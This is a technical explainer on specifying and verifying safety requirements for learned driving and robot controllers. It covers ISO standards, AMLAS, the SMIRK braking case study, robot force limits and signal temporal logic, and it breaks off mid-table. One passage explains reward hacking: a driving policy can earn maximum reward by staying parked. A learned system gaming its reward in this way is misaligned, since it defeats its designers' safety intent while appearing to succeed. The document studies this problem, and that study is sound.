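# Specifying and verifying safety objectives for learned controllers that act on camera and sensor input

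## What a learned controller is and what has to be shown about it

A learned controller controls a machine using a function that engineers trained instead of writing out as rules. This function, called the learned policy, is nearly always a neural network. It maps camera images and other sensor data to an action, such as a steering angle or a braking force, or to a planned path for the next few seconds. The controller includes everything between the sensors and the actuators (the motors, brakes or control surfaces that move the machine), which means the policy and any conventional code around it. Such controllers now drive cars and robots, and aviation has begun to adopt them for narrower jobs.

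An uncontroversial objective for a learned controller is that it should not injure people. Specifying that objective means stating it precisely enough for a program to check whether a given drive met it, and verifying it means showing that the controller meets the specification. Both tasks are harder than they are for ordinary software. The reasons are easiest to see in an example where a car controlled by a camera-based policy is travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian steps into its path.

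### The control loop

In *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) divide a vision-based machine into four parts. A sensor turns the true state, meaning the actual positions and speeds, into an image. A perception network estimates the state from the image, and control code turns that estimate into a command. The machine's dynamics then turn the command into a new true state, which the sensor captures in the next image. Their example is an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi. The network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and the code steers to reduce that distance. The safety property is that the distance never exceeds the limit beyond which the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

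The property concerns the true distance, but the steering code receives only an estimate of it. A proof about the code alone therefore shows little about the property until someone bounds the error in the estimate, which is hard because no tractable formula describes how a real scene becomes pixels. The error may also shrink or grow with each pass through the control loop, because a slightly wrong command moves the machine to a slightly wrong place, which changes the next image and so the next command. Mitra and colleagues leave out the environment's own motion for simplicity. On a street, that motion is most of the problem, since pedestrians move too and may respond to what the car does.

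### Three designs

The oldest design puts a perception network in front of conventional code. The network outputs "pedestrian, 15 m ahead", and hand-written routines handle prediction, planning and braking. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, find this design attractive because each module has a clear technical objective and its failures are fairly easy to interpret. After a crash, an investigator can check whether the pedestrian was in the list of detected objects. The design is weak where the modules connect, because engineers may tune a detector for scores that matter little to planning, and every earlier error carries through to the planner.

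An end-to-end network is a single trained function from image to action. Early versions such as ALVINN, and later PilotNet, mapped an image of the road directly to a steering command. Most current ones output a path, which a separate control routine follows. Guan and colleagues point out that many of them keep a lot of internal structure, such as an overhead map of the scene or forecasts of where other road users will go. They count as end-to-end because training shapes all of it to improve the final plan. An evaluator could mistake these intermediate outputs for the object list of the older design, but they do not do the same job. The network may mark a pedestrian correctly on its map and still plan a path through that spot, because only training links the plan to the map.

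A vision-language-action model (VLA) builds on a network pretrained on images and text. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write it as

a_t = H(F(x | θ)),

where x is the input at time t (camera images, the vehicle's own speed and steering, often an instruction such as "turn left"), F is the pretrained network with weights θ, and H is the part that converts F's internal representation into an action a_t. The action may take the form of waypoints, of direct steering and brake values, or of words. The hope is that general knowledge from pretraining will help in scenes that driving data rarely contain. Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA announced in August 2026, has 34 billion parameters, takes images from up to seven cameras and produces a path together with a written account of the reasons for it. The written account is useful to engineers,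 but it need not match what produced the path, and Guan and colleagues list a mismatch between explanation and action among the risks of the design.

Manufacturers also combine the designs. According to 日経ビジネス電子版's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored Japanese event report, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun told an industry summit in September 2026 that the in-car version is reduced to about 2 billion parameters and runs beside a classical stack. He said an arbitration layer chooses between the two proposed paths. The network in the car is therefore different from the one scored on public benchmarks, and the large model's results may not hold for the small one.

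### From intent to behaviour

In conventional code, an inspector can find the line that applies the brakes when the time to collision (the time until contact if everyone keeps their current speed and direction) falls below a threshold. The inspector can trace that threshold to a written requirement and ask for it to be changed. A neural network has no such line, only millions or billions of numerical weights. "Avoid people" exists in it, if at all, as a pattern in how the outputs change when people appear in the images.

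Training sets the weights that determine how a learned controller responds to its input. Imitation learning adjusts the weights until the controller's outputs match what human drivers did in recordings. Reinforcement learning lets the controller act, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the weights to favour actions that earned a high numerical reward.

The loss of the readable rule matters most in aviation, where certification traces software back to requirements. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, observe that a learned system's intent comes from training, not from "shall" statements, and that engineers have little means of linking a requirement to particular weights. A standard way to check the quality of software tests is to measure what share of the code they run. This check fails for a neural network because every input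 exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can score 100%. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* makes the general point that conventional techniques assume a designer who can explain every aspect of the design, and that such explanations do not readily extend to a system that learned its task.

A safety goal has to shape the controller's behaviour indirectly, through requirements, training and testing, and part of it can be lost at each stage. The losses begin before training. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes safety requirements as scattered across regulations, incident reports, domain expertise and unstated expectations. Whoever gathers them must also define the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions (roads, speeds, weather, light)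 in which the system has to work. If the domain includes dusk, the training data need pedestrians at dusk. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that Europe's aviation regulator gives only limited guidance on how to carry such operational assumptions down to the network.

Recordings of good driving contain few pedestrians at 15 m, because good drivers seldom get into that position, so a network can match the recordings almost everywhere and still respond wrongly in this case. Training on rewards can instead lead to reward hacking, which Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) cite in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. In reward hacking, a policy collects its reward through behaviour its designers did not want. For example, a car rewarded only for keeping clear of pedestrians could get the maximum reward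 by staying parked. In practice, the six recent driving models tested in *ReactBench-AD* (2026) largely failed to react to imminent hazards in their path.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Testing should catch what was lost in training, but open-loop testing, the easiest kind to run, misses much of it. An open-loop test feeds the policy recorded data and scores the resulting plan without carrying it out. A closed-loop test, on a track or in a simulator, executes the policy's actions, so they affect its next input.

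Suppose a recording shows a human driver braking for the pedestrian. The recorded car slows down regardless of what the policy outputs, and the policy receives the falling speed as part of its input, so it can score well by continuing the deceleration that the human began. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier result in which a simple network that received the car's speed and acceleration, but no images, achieved what was then the best open-loop performance on a standard driving dataset.

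Wang and colleagues then compared published results for methods with both open-loop and closed-loop scores. Across seven methods, the distance between planned and recorded path had no significant rank correlation with closed-loop driving score (−0.36, p = 0.43). A newer open-loop score, which counts collisions, departures from the road and progress along it, had a correlation of 0.90 across eight methods. This score could help developers rank models without running closed-loop tests, though eight methods are very few. The high correlation is weaker evidence about safety. The collision component alone correlated at 0.45, partly because all eight methods scored near the ceiling, and the closed-loop score also rewards finishing the route. The method with the best collision component came only fifth in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for slow driving.

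A model can score well on recorded scenes and still fail many ordinary turns when it drives in simulation. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested four leading models whose plans succeeded on 86–95% of turns when scored one at a time on recorded scenes. In photorealistic closed-loop simulators, under a more lenient rule, the same models passed 9–68% of turns across models and simulators, while the recorded human drives passed 88–100%. Small heading errors inside the junction cause part of the problem. Rotating the car by 4° at the entry made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed, while shifting it sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs. The recorded scenes could not reveal this because their views all come from on or near the human driver's path.

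### Verification and validation

Verification establishes that a system meets its specification. Validation establishes that the specification captures what people wanted. Pezze and Young warn in their software-testing textbook that conforming to a specification differs from meeting users' real needs. NASA's engineering guidance describes verification as proof of compliance with each "shall" statement, by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. Researchers in formal methods use "verification" more strictly, to mean a mathematical proof that covers every case in the model, so a claim that a controller is "verified" means little until one knows which usage applies.

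A specification might require the controller to brake at full force whenever it detects a pedestrian in the car's path within 20 m. A policy that never detects anyone satisfies this requirement, so verification can succeed even though the car hits a pedestrian. The specification should instead refer to pedestrians who are actually there. Even then it needs validation, because it requires full braking for someone 19 m away when the car is moving at walking pace, and false braking (hard braking when nothing called for it) can itself cause a crash.

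An IEEE article on the software site InfoQ calls for validating requirements whenever they pass from one domain to another. This happens several times for a learned controller, as a goal is turned into a requirement, the requirement into a formula, and the formula into a reward or a choice of training data. Checking each version only against the previous one lets small losses of meaning add up unnoticed, so each version must also be checked against the original goal.

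### The running example in numbers

At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 m every second. Assume that 0.5 s passes between the moment the pedestrian becomes visible and the moment the brakes act fully, and that the car then slows at a constant 8 m/s². With speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the stopping distance is

v·t + v²/(2a) = 6.9 m + 12.1 m = 19 m.

If the pedestrian appears 15 m ahead, the delay uses up 6.9 m and leaves 8.1 m for braking. The speed at impact is √(v² − 2a × 8.1 m), or about 8 m/s (29 km/h).

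These are round assumptions, not measurements of a particular car, and the result is sensitive to them:

| Case | Stopping distance | Outcome with the pedestrian at 15 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 19.0 m | impact at 29 km/h |
| Delay of 1.0 s | 26.0 m | impact at 48 km/h |
| Braking at 5 m/s² | 26.2 m | impact at 38 km/h |
| Approach at 40 km/h | 13.3 m | car stops 1.7 m short |

The half second has to cover the camera, the network's computation and the build-up of brake pressure, so the policy must call for full braking on the first usable image. A deceleration of 8 m/s² requires a dry road and good tyres. The 15 m figure applies only if the view is clear from that distance on, the pedestrian stays in the path, and the car does not swerve.

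On these assumptions no policy can prevent the collision by braking alone, so the car cannot meet the requirement "never hit a pedestrian". The best available braking still removes two thirds of the car's kinetic energy before impact, and a missed hazard (an emergency response that fails to come, or comes too late or too weakly) loses some or all of that reduction. The highest speed from which the car can stop within 15 m is 12 m/s, about 43 km/h. The requirement therefore has to cover both the emergency response and how fast the car may approach a place from which someone could step out.

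### What a run of clean tests is worth

Suppose the policy passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. Unless n is small, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Showing a failure rate of at most 1 in 100 at this confidence level therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

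For example, the human drives in Gao and colleagues' benchmark passed every turn that counted in one simulator with 57 turns. The rule of three puts the failure rate at no more than 3/57, or about 5%. Gao and colleagues report a 95% interval for the pass rate that reaches down to 94%, slightly below the 95% implied by the rule, as expected if the interval splits its 5% between two ends.

Independence is the assumption that most often fails. In another simulator, Gao and colleagues drove each of 99 turns from eight slightly different starts, for a total of 792 drives. For most models, the outcome varied between starts on only 23–41% of the turns, so treating the drives as 792 independent trials would make the bound much too tight. The trials must also resemble the conditions of use and all test the same policy. Retraining produces a different policy, so earlier runs without failures no longer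 support the bound by themselves.

### The steps of the work

Current safety standards for AI and autonomous systems presuppose a common chain, according to *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026): identified hazards lead to requirements, requirements to metrics, and metrics to traceable evidence. For a learned controller the work runs in roughly this order, with returns to earlier steps whenever a later one turns up a fault:

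1. Fix the operational design domain, list the hazards in it, and turn each into a requirement with a threshold.
2. Write the requirements as specifications that a program can check.
3. Build the safety objective into the training data, the reward or the constraints on training.
4. Test whether the policy's actions change when a hazard appears.
5. Prove what is provable about the network and the loop, including a bound on perception error.
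6. Add a component that checks proposed actions during operation and replaces unsafe ones.
7. Search in simulation for scenarios that break the specification.
8. Test the emergency responses against a fixed pass mark.
9. Monitor the deployed system and feed its failures back into the first step.

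## Turning "do not harm people" into measurable requirements

To make "do not harm people" measurable, engineers must decide which harms count, how rare each must be, and which part of the machine has to prevent it. Carmakers do this through hazard analysis, which sets limits on how often a component may fail. Makers of industrial robots that work beside people also limit the force of contact.

### From a harm to a safety goal

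The usual procedure for cars comes from ISO 26262, an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. A team lists the ways the vehicle could misbehave, pairs each with a driving situation, and rates the pair on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries). Exposure measures how common the situation is and runs from E0 to E4, where E4 covers situations that take up more than 10% of driving time. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures whether the driver or other people could prevent the harm. At C1, at least 99% of them could, and at C3, fewer than 90% could.

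Together, the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how strict the development process must be. If no rating is zero, adding their digits gives the same result as the standard's table. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

The failure "the car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path at 50 km/h" has severity S3, and in this example the team rates its exposure E3. If an attentive driver would nearly always brake in time, controllability is C1 and the total of 7 gives ASIL A. Without a driver, controllability is C3 and the same failure rises to ASIL C. The choice of situation matters as much. A pedestrian who steps out 15 m ahead leaves 1.1 s before contact, which is too little for most drivers, so C1 would be hard to defend even with someone at the wheel.

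The team then states a safety goal, which is a requirement on the whole vehicle. The running example needs two safety goals, because braking alone cannot prevent that collision. The car must brake fully as soon as a pedestrian is in its path, and when approaching places that could hide a pedestrian, it must drive slowly enough to stop.

Allocation divides each goal among components. The team might divide the half second between the pedestrian's appearance and full braking into 0.1 s for the camera, 0.1 s for the network and 0.3 s for the brakes, then test each component separately. Allocation can't go as far with an end-to-end policy, because it has no separate detector that the team could require to "report every pedestrian". The team has to apply that requirement to the policy's action instead.

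### The standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes the standard as covering systematic faults and random hardware faults, such as a software bug that drops the brake command or a broken camera cable.

A car can also hit someone when every part works as designed, such as when low sun washes the pedestrian out of the image. ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", deals with such cases. It also covers foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate attacks. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022), which is about the SMIRK braking system, describes the standard's process as a loop. Engineers analyse each risk and look for the conditions that trigger it. They test the hazardous scenarios they know about, search for ones they don't, and estimate how likely the car is to meet those that remain.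 If the remaining risk is too high, they change the function and start again.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI. It is a "publicly available specification", which is less settled than a full standard. It covers unwanted vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors of AI elements. It focuses on machine learning without going into particular methods such as deep neural networks. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers should derive the AI requirements from several inputs, including the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, a definition of its possible inputs, and any weaknesses found in operation.

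A camera-based driving policy needs all three of these documents, but some systems need fewer. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* applies only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates a battery's charge, because that system has no complex sensors.

Even together, these standards do not explain where the numerical targets should come from. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves in some conditions and hand control back to a person on request. The gap is wider for language models. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds that ISO/PAS 8800 gives only a few short sections to value alignment, and that neither it nor ISO 21448 yet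 offers complete solutions for such models in vehicles. In February 2026, ISO moved ISO/PAS 8800 to the stage "to be revised".

### AMLAS

Standards of this kind do not specify how a developer should gather the evidence or argue that it is enough. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, University of York, 2021) offers a method for building a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. AMLAS covers the part of the safety case that concerns the learned component, in six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends in a written argument, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage if a result is bad.

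In one of its examples, the car's detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 m away. For the network, this becomes a requirement that no rectangle it draws around a person be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest rectangle that holds the whole person. A program can check this second requirement on any labelled image, but linking it to safety takes further assumptions about how a badly drawn rectangle affects the braking.

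AMLAS does not supply the acceptable risk either, but requires it as an input. Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking it from the performance of an existing system, from standards, or from the judgement of people who know the setting. Their method focuses on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples before deployment, and they say only that reinforcement learning may benefit from parts of it.

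### SMIRK's top rule

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS from start to finish to SMIRK, a driver-assistance system that can only brake and runs in a simulator. They built it in a Swedish industry and university project. SMIRK uses the older, modular design. A radar tracks objects and calculates the time to collision. When this falls below 4 s, a neural network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the object looks like the training data, and a few hand-written rules check that it is physically plausible. If the object passes both checks, conventional code applies full braking.

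The top requirement is that SMIRK brakes "if and only if" it is about to hit a pedestrian. Violating the "if" half means missing a pedestrian, and violating the "only if" half means braking falsely, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. Their hazard workshop rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, since the driver can still brake. It rated false braking as somewhat less severe, though possibly fatal, and hardly controllable, because the driver has no chance to counteract it. They give no exposure ratings, so the ISO 26262 integrity level (ASIL) of each hazard can't be determined. At equal exposure, the standard would probably rank false braking above a missed pedestrian, because the driver can compensate only for the latter. This difference in controllability disappears in a driverless car, where no driver can brake for a missed pedestrian.

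The word "imminent" also needs a number, and SMIRK uses the 4 s threshold. At the system's top speed of 70 km/h (19.4 m/s), this puts a stationary pedestrian 4 × 19.4 = 78 m away, which fits the 80 m range in most of the other requirements. Under the running example's assumptions (a 0.5 s delay and braking at 8 m/s²), a car at 70 km/h stops in 33 m, so braking at 78 m leaves about 45 m unused.

On a real street, braking fully 4 s before a predicted collision would be very early. Many pedestrians would still stop at the kerb or hurry across, so a car that braked for all of them would brake unnecessarily much of the time. SMIRK avoids this problem because its operational design domain includes only pedestrians who keep a constant speed and direction, so a predicted collision always happens unless the car acts.

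The rest of the domain is just as narrow: a rural single-lane road with clear markings, clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, moving at less than 15 km/h. Borg and colleagues chose ideal conditions so that they could finish a complete safety case, which still required 34 documents and other items.

### The numbers and what they permit

The main numerical requirements apply to pedestrians on or near the road once the time to collision measured by radar is under 4 s. Independent testers measured the results on simulated figures and shapes that were not in the networks' training data.

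| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With the anomaly filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK must also locate a pedestrian to within 50 cm and process ten images a second. It met both requirements. The largest position error was about 13 cm, and the slowest image took 52 ms to process.

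Borg and colleagues took the 93% figure from an example in AMLAS, then checked that it worked for SMIRK. They used earlier research to set the limits on misses and false positives. None of these detection limits comes from a tolerable number of injuries, so the objection about missing risk targets applies here too. Meeting the limits shows that the detector satisfies its specification, but not how many people a fleet of cars using it would hit.

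The 7% limit applies to individual images, so the risk to a pedestrian also depends on whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. At 70 km/h, a car that has not braked by 50 m from a pedestrian has 0.86 s, or about eight images, before it can no longer stop in time. If each image had an independent 7% chance of a miss, eight misses in a row would be extremely rare. But a detector that missed the same 7% of people in every image and always detected the rest would also meet the limit, and the car would fail to brake for one person in 14. The five-image requirement is meant to catch such runs of misses.

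In the running example, the pedestrian appears at 15 m, so even one missed image matters. It adds 0.1 s to the delay and raises the impact speed from 29 to 33 km/h.

The limit on false positives (0.1% per image) is 70 times tighter than the limit on missed pedestrians (7%) because braking is rarely needed. Suppose the radar flags 1,000 objects and only one is a pedestrian in danger. A 7% failure rate for people means an average of 0.07 missed pedestrians. If each of the other 999 objects stays in view for 20 images, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per image gives each about a 2% chance of at least one false detection, so the car brakes unnecessarily about 20 times.

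### Missed pedestrians against false braking

A detector of this kind reports a pedestrian when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false braking but increases missed pedestrians. Borg and colleagues set theirs at 0.448, which gave 0.1% false positives per image on the development data. The rate was twice as high on the unseen figures and shapes, so the detector alone failed the requirement.

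The anomaly filter, called a safety cage, brought the rate down to 0.015%. It is a network trained to compress and reconstruct images of pedestrians from the training data. When the reconstruction is poor, the filter treats the object as unfamiliar and rejects it. It rejected every cube and pyramid in the test, but it also rejected people. Misses within 50 m rose from 165 images to 2,927, and 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses involved one figure, a male construction worker.

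The published counts imply that the complete component missed the worker in roughly 8% of images within 50 m, above the 7% limit. The average miss rate was only 3.2% because the component missed the other two test figures, a woman in business clothes and a child, much less often. Borg and colleagues looked separately at children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and found a miss rate of 0.81%. The training set contained two men and a woman in ordinary clothes, so the component most likely missed the worker because the worker's clothing was unfamiliar. If so, SMIRK's requirement to reject input unlike the training data conflicts with its requirement to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance.

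Another design choice makes this worse because once the filter rejects an object, SMIRK keeps treating it as an anomaly, whatever later images show. If the filter wrongly rejects a real person, even briefly, the error can therefore last for the rest of the encounter.

The same filter also causes the complete component to fail the five-image requirement as written, which allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences. The detector alone meets that limit, but the complete component has two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences. Borg and colleagues checked this result against a limit of 3% instead, and they conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements.

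False positives are also a poor measure of false braking. The test counts a detection as false when the network's rectangle overlaps too little with the correct one, even if a pedestrian is inside it. The filter rejected every simple shape, so the 23 remaining false positives came from images of people, and braking would have been right if the person was on a collision course. Only a test of the whole system can measure how often the car brakes unnecessarily.

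### The system tests

For those tests, Borg and colleagues varied the pedestrian's starting side, distance, appearance, speed and direction, and the car's speed. They ran 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations, chosen so that every pair of values occurs together at least once (a child with a fast car, say, or a perpendicular crossing with a close start). Most combinations of three or more conditions went untested.

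SMIRK began braking on the first possible image in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 m away and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 m/s. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 m/s before hitting them. Both collisions count as passes because the criterion was that SMIRK should start to brake. A requirement needs to set a maximum impact speed or a minimum speed reduction before impact to catch braking that comes too late.

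To test for false braking, Borg and colleagues sent spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids across the road in 13 scenarios, and SMIRK braked for none of them. It also passed repeats of all the scenarios with values shifted by up to 10%. Simple shapes on an empty road are an easy test, and Borg and colleagues partly concede this when they warn that simulated data offer little variety in non-pedestrian examples. A shadow, a poster of a person or a pedestrian waiting at the kerb would be harder. The number of scenarios is also small. Even if the 25 pedestrian scenarios were independent random trials, 25 passes would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 11%.

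### Whom the requirements leave out

SMIRK must recognise pedestrians in any upright pose. Its requirements exclude people sitting or lying on the road, so a car that drove over someone who had fallen would still meet the requirements. A developer may restrict the domain in this way. With a "daytime only" restriction, however, the car can detect darkness and switch the function off, while detecting a fallen person takes the ability that the requirements omit. Someone else must therefore handle the hazard, in SMIRK's case the driver.

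Another gap is that the numerical requirements apply only to objects the radar has already flagged, so a pedestrian the radar misses does not count as a violation. The simulator could reveal little about such misses because every simulated pedestrian had the same radar signature.

SMIRK remains a research system. RISE's *SMIRK*, the project's public code repository, restricts it to simulation and assumes that the surrounding development complies with ISO 26262. ISO 21448 was still a draft when Borg and colleagues wrote, but it became a full standard in 2022, and ISO/PAS 8800 followed in 2024. A team repeating the exercise now would have firmer rules for process and data, but would still have to work out its own equivalents of the 7% and 0.1% figures.

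### Robots that may touch people

A factory robot that hands parts to a worker will sometimes touch the worker, so a ban on contact would rule out the task. According to *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021), safety measures must either prevent collisions or keep their force and pressure below limits for each region of the body. Those limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) report in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard, ISO 10218-2, carries them over unchanged. The new edition also applies the term "collaborative" only to applications, no longer to robots themselves, which makes sense because even a gentle robot arm can be dangerous if it holds a sharp tool.

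A controller cannot look up a force before the collision has happened, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. Zanella and colleagues set out the derivation. It treats the robot and the body part as two masses, m_R and m_H, with a spring of stiffness k between them for the soft tissue. At the moment of greatest compression both masses move at the same speed, and the spring has absorbed the energy ½μv², where v is the closing speed and μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H). A spring under force F stores F²/(2k). Setting the two equal at the permitted force gives

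v_max = F_max / √(μk).

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023) list the standard's values in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*. The last column below applies the formula to a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg.

| Body region | Permitted force | Stiffness | Effective mass | Speed limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.14 m/s |
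| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.31 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.39 m/s |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 50 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.33 m/s |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 0.68 m/s |

The hand and the chest have the same force limit, but the robot may approach a hand that is free to move at twice the speed, because a hand is light and gives way. This limit applies to slow, sustained contact such as clamping. For contacts shorter than half a second, the standard generally allows at least double the force, which also doubles the allowed speed.

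The values rest largely on measurements of pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz slowly pressed a small plunger against 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body and recorded when the pressure became painful. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from the German accident insurers who commissioned the work, says the insurers' institute also searched the literature for injury data. The doubling for brief contacts began as an estimate, and the institute later ran impact tests with the Fraunhofer research organisation to check such factors.

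A limit based on the start of pain can still allow most people to feel some. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* describes the third quartile of the measured thresholds as the customary value for a limit, and at that value three quarters of the measurements have already reached pain. In the paper's experiment, pain began below the limits in ISO/TS 15066 and became unbearable above them, and very few of the people who reached that point had even minor bruises. The limits therefore appear to allow some pain while keeping a margin before injury, at least for the people tested.

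The people tested were a narrow group. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 Korean men. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* tested 37 people and found that results differ considerably between studies because the contact conditions differ. Healthy adults are a reasonable sample for a factory, but not for a home with children or frail people. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016) states that it does not apply to non-industrial robots. It also says the values are expected to change. *Collaborative Safety*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, lists a successor on biomechanical thresholds that began in June 2025.

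Where contact would be too dangerous, ISO/TS 15066 allows a robot to work near people if it keeps far enough away to stop before anyone reaches it. The required separation is the distance the person can cover while the robot reacts and stops, plus the distance the robot covers in that time. It also includes allowances for errors in both positions and for how far a hand can reach past the sensor before the sensor detects it. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot arm that is approaching at 1 m/s, and the arm takes 0.1 s to react and 0.3 s to stop. The person covers 0.64 m and the arm 0.25 m, so the separation must be 0.89 m before any allowances. If the camera may misplace the person by 0.3 m, the separation must be 1.19 m. Unlike SMIRK's percentages, this requirement includes the perception error in the separation distance, and it holds only if someone can show that the error stays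 within 0.3 m.

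## Writing requirements that a program can check

The safety goal "brake fully as soon as a pedestrian is in the car's path" is too vague for a program to check. Someone has to decide how many seconds "as soon as" allows, what deceleration counts as full braking, and how wide the path is. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a popular notation for recording those decisions. Its formulas describe quantities that change over time, such as a car's speed, and can include deadlines.

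### Always and eventually

The simplest STL formula compares a quantity with a threshold, as in gap > 0. "Not", "and", "or" and "implies" combine such comparisons, and temporal operators fix when they must hold. "Always", written G, requires a condition at every moment. "Eventually within t seconds", written F[0, t], requires it at some moment before the deadline. For the running example, a specification of the outcome is

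G (gap > 0),

where the gap is the distance along the car's path from its front bumper to the pedestrian. A specification of the response is

G (appears → F[0, 0.5 s] deceleration ≥ 7 m/s²).

The arrow means "implies", and "appears" is true at the moment a pedestrian in the path comes into view. The threshold is a little below the 8 m/s² that the car can reach, so light braking does not satisfy the formula. A car that brakes hard only for an instant would still satisfy it. The engineer can rule this out by adding the operator "until" to require that the deceleration last until the car has stopped or the path is clear.

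The outcome specification is closer to what people want, and a car can satisfy it either by steering around the pedestrian or by approaching slowly enough to stop gently. It is the better choice wherever a well-driven car could avoid the collision. If the pedestrian is 15 m away and the car is travelling at 50 km/h, every controller that can only brake violates it, so we can't tell from a violation whether the policy did anything wrong. The response specification is better in that case because it distinguishes a policy that braked at once from one that never reacted. Elsewhere, it can reject a car that swerves successfully and accept one that drives past a row of parked vans at 80 km/h, brakes within the required time and still kills someone.

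Neither formula forbids false braking. That takes an operator that refers to the past, such as "once", written O:

G (deceleration ≥ 7 m/s² → O[0, 3 s] appears).

The car may then brake hard only if a pedestrian appeared in its path during the previous 3 s, which covers the half-second delay and the 1.7 s the car needs to stop. A full specification would add other legitimate reasons to brake.

Engineers also make mistakes when translating ordinary sentences into formulas. The deadline in "When a pedestrian appears, brake and sound the horn within 0.5 s" could apply to both actions or only to the horn. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes a translation that preserves such ambiguities instead of silently picking one reading. Language models can now draft the formulas. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed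 Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses them to do this for driving scenarios and ties each quantity to particular road users and a physical unit. For example, it defines the gap between two cars as the length along a named lane from the front of one to the rear of the other.

### The robustness score

A program can also compute a robustness score, which measures by how much a drive satisfies a specification (a positive score) or violates it (a negative score). *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) lists the basic rules. A comparison such as v ≥ c scores v − c. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher. "Always" extends "and" over time by taking the lowest score in the interval, while "eventually" takes the highest.

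The score for the outcome specification is therefore the smallest gap during the drive. Suppose the pedestrian first becomes visible at 25 m and stays in the path. The car travels at 13.9 m/s during the delay t and then needs 12.1 m to stop, so the score is 25 − 13.9t − 12.1 metres.

| Delay before full braking | Outcome score | Response score | Time margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
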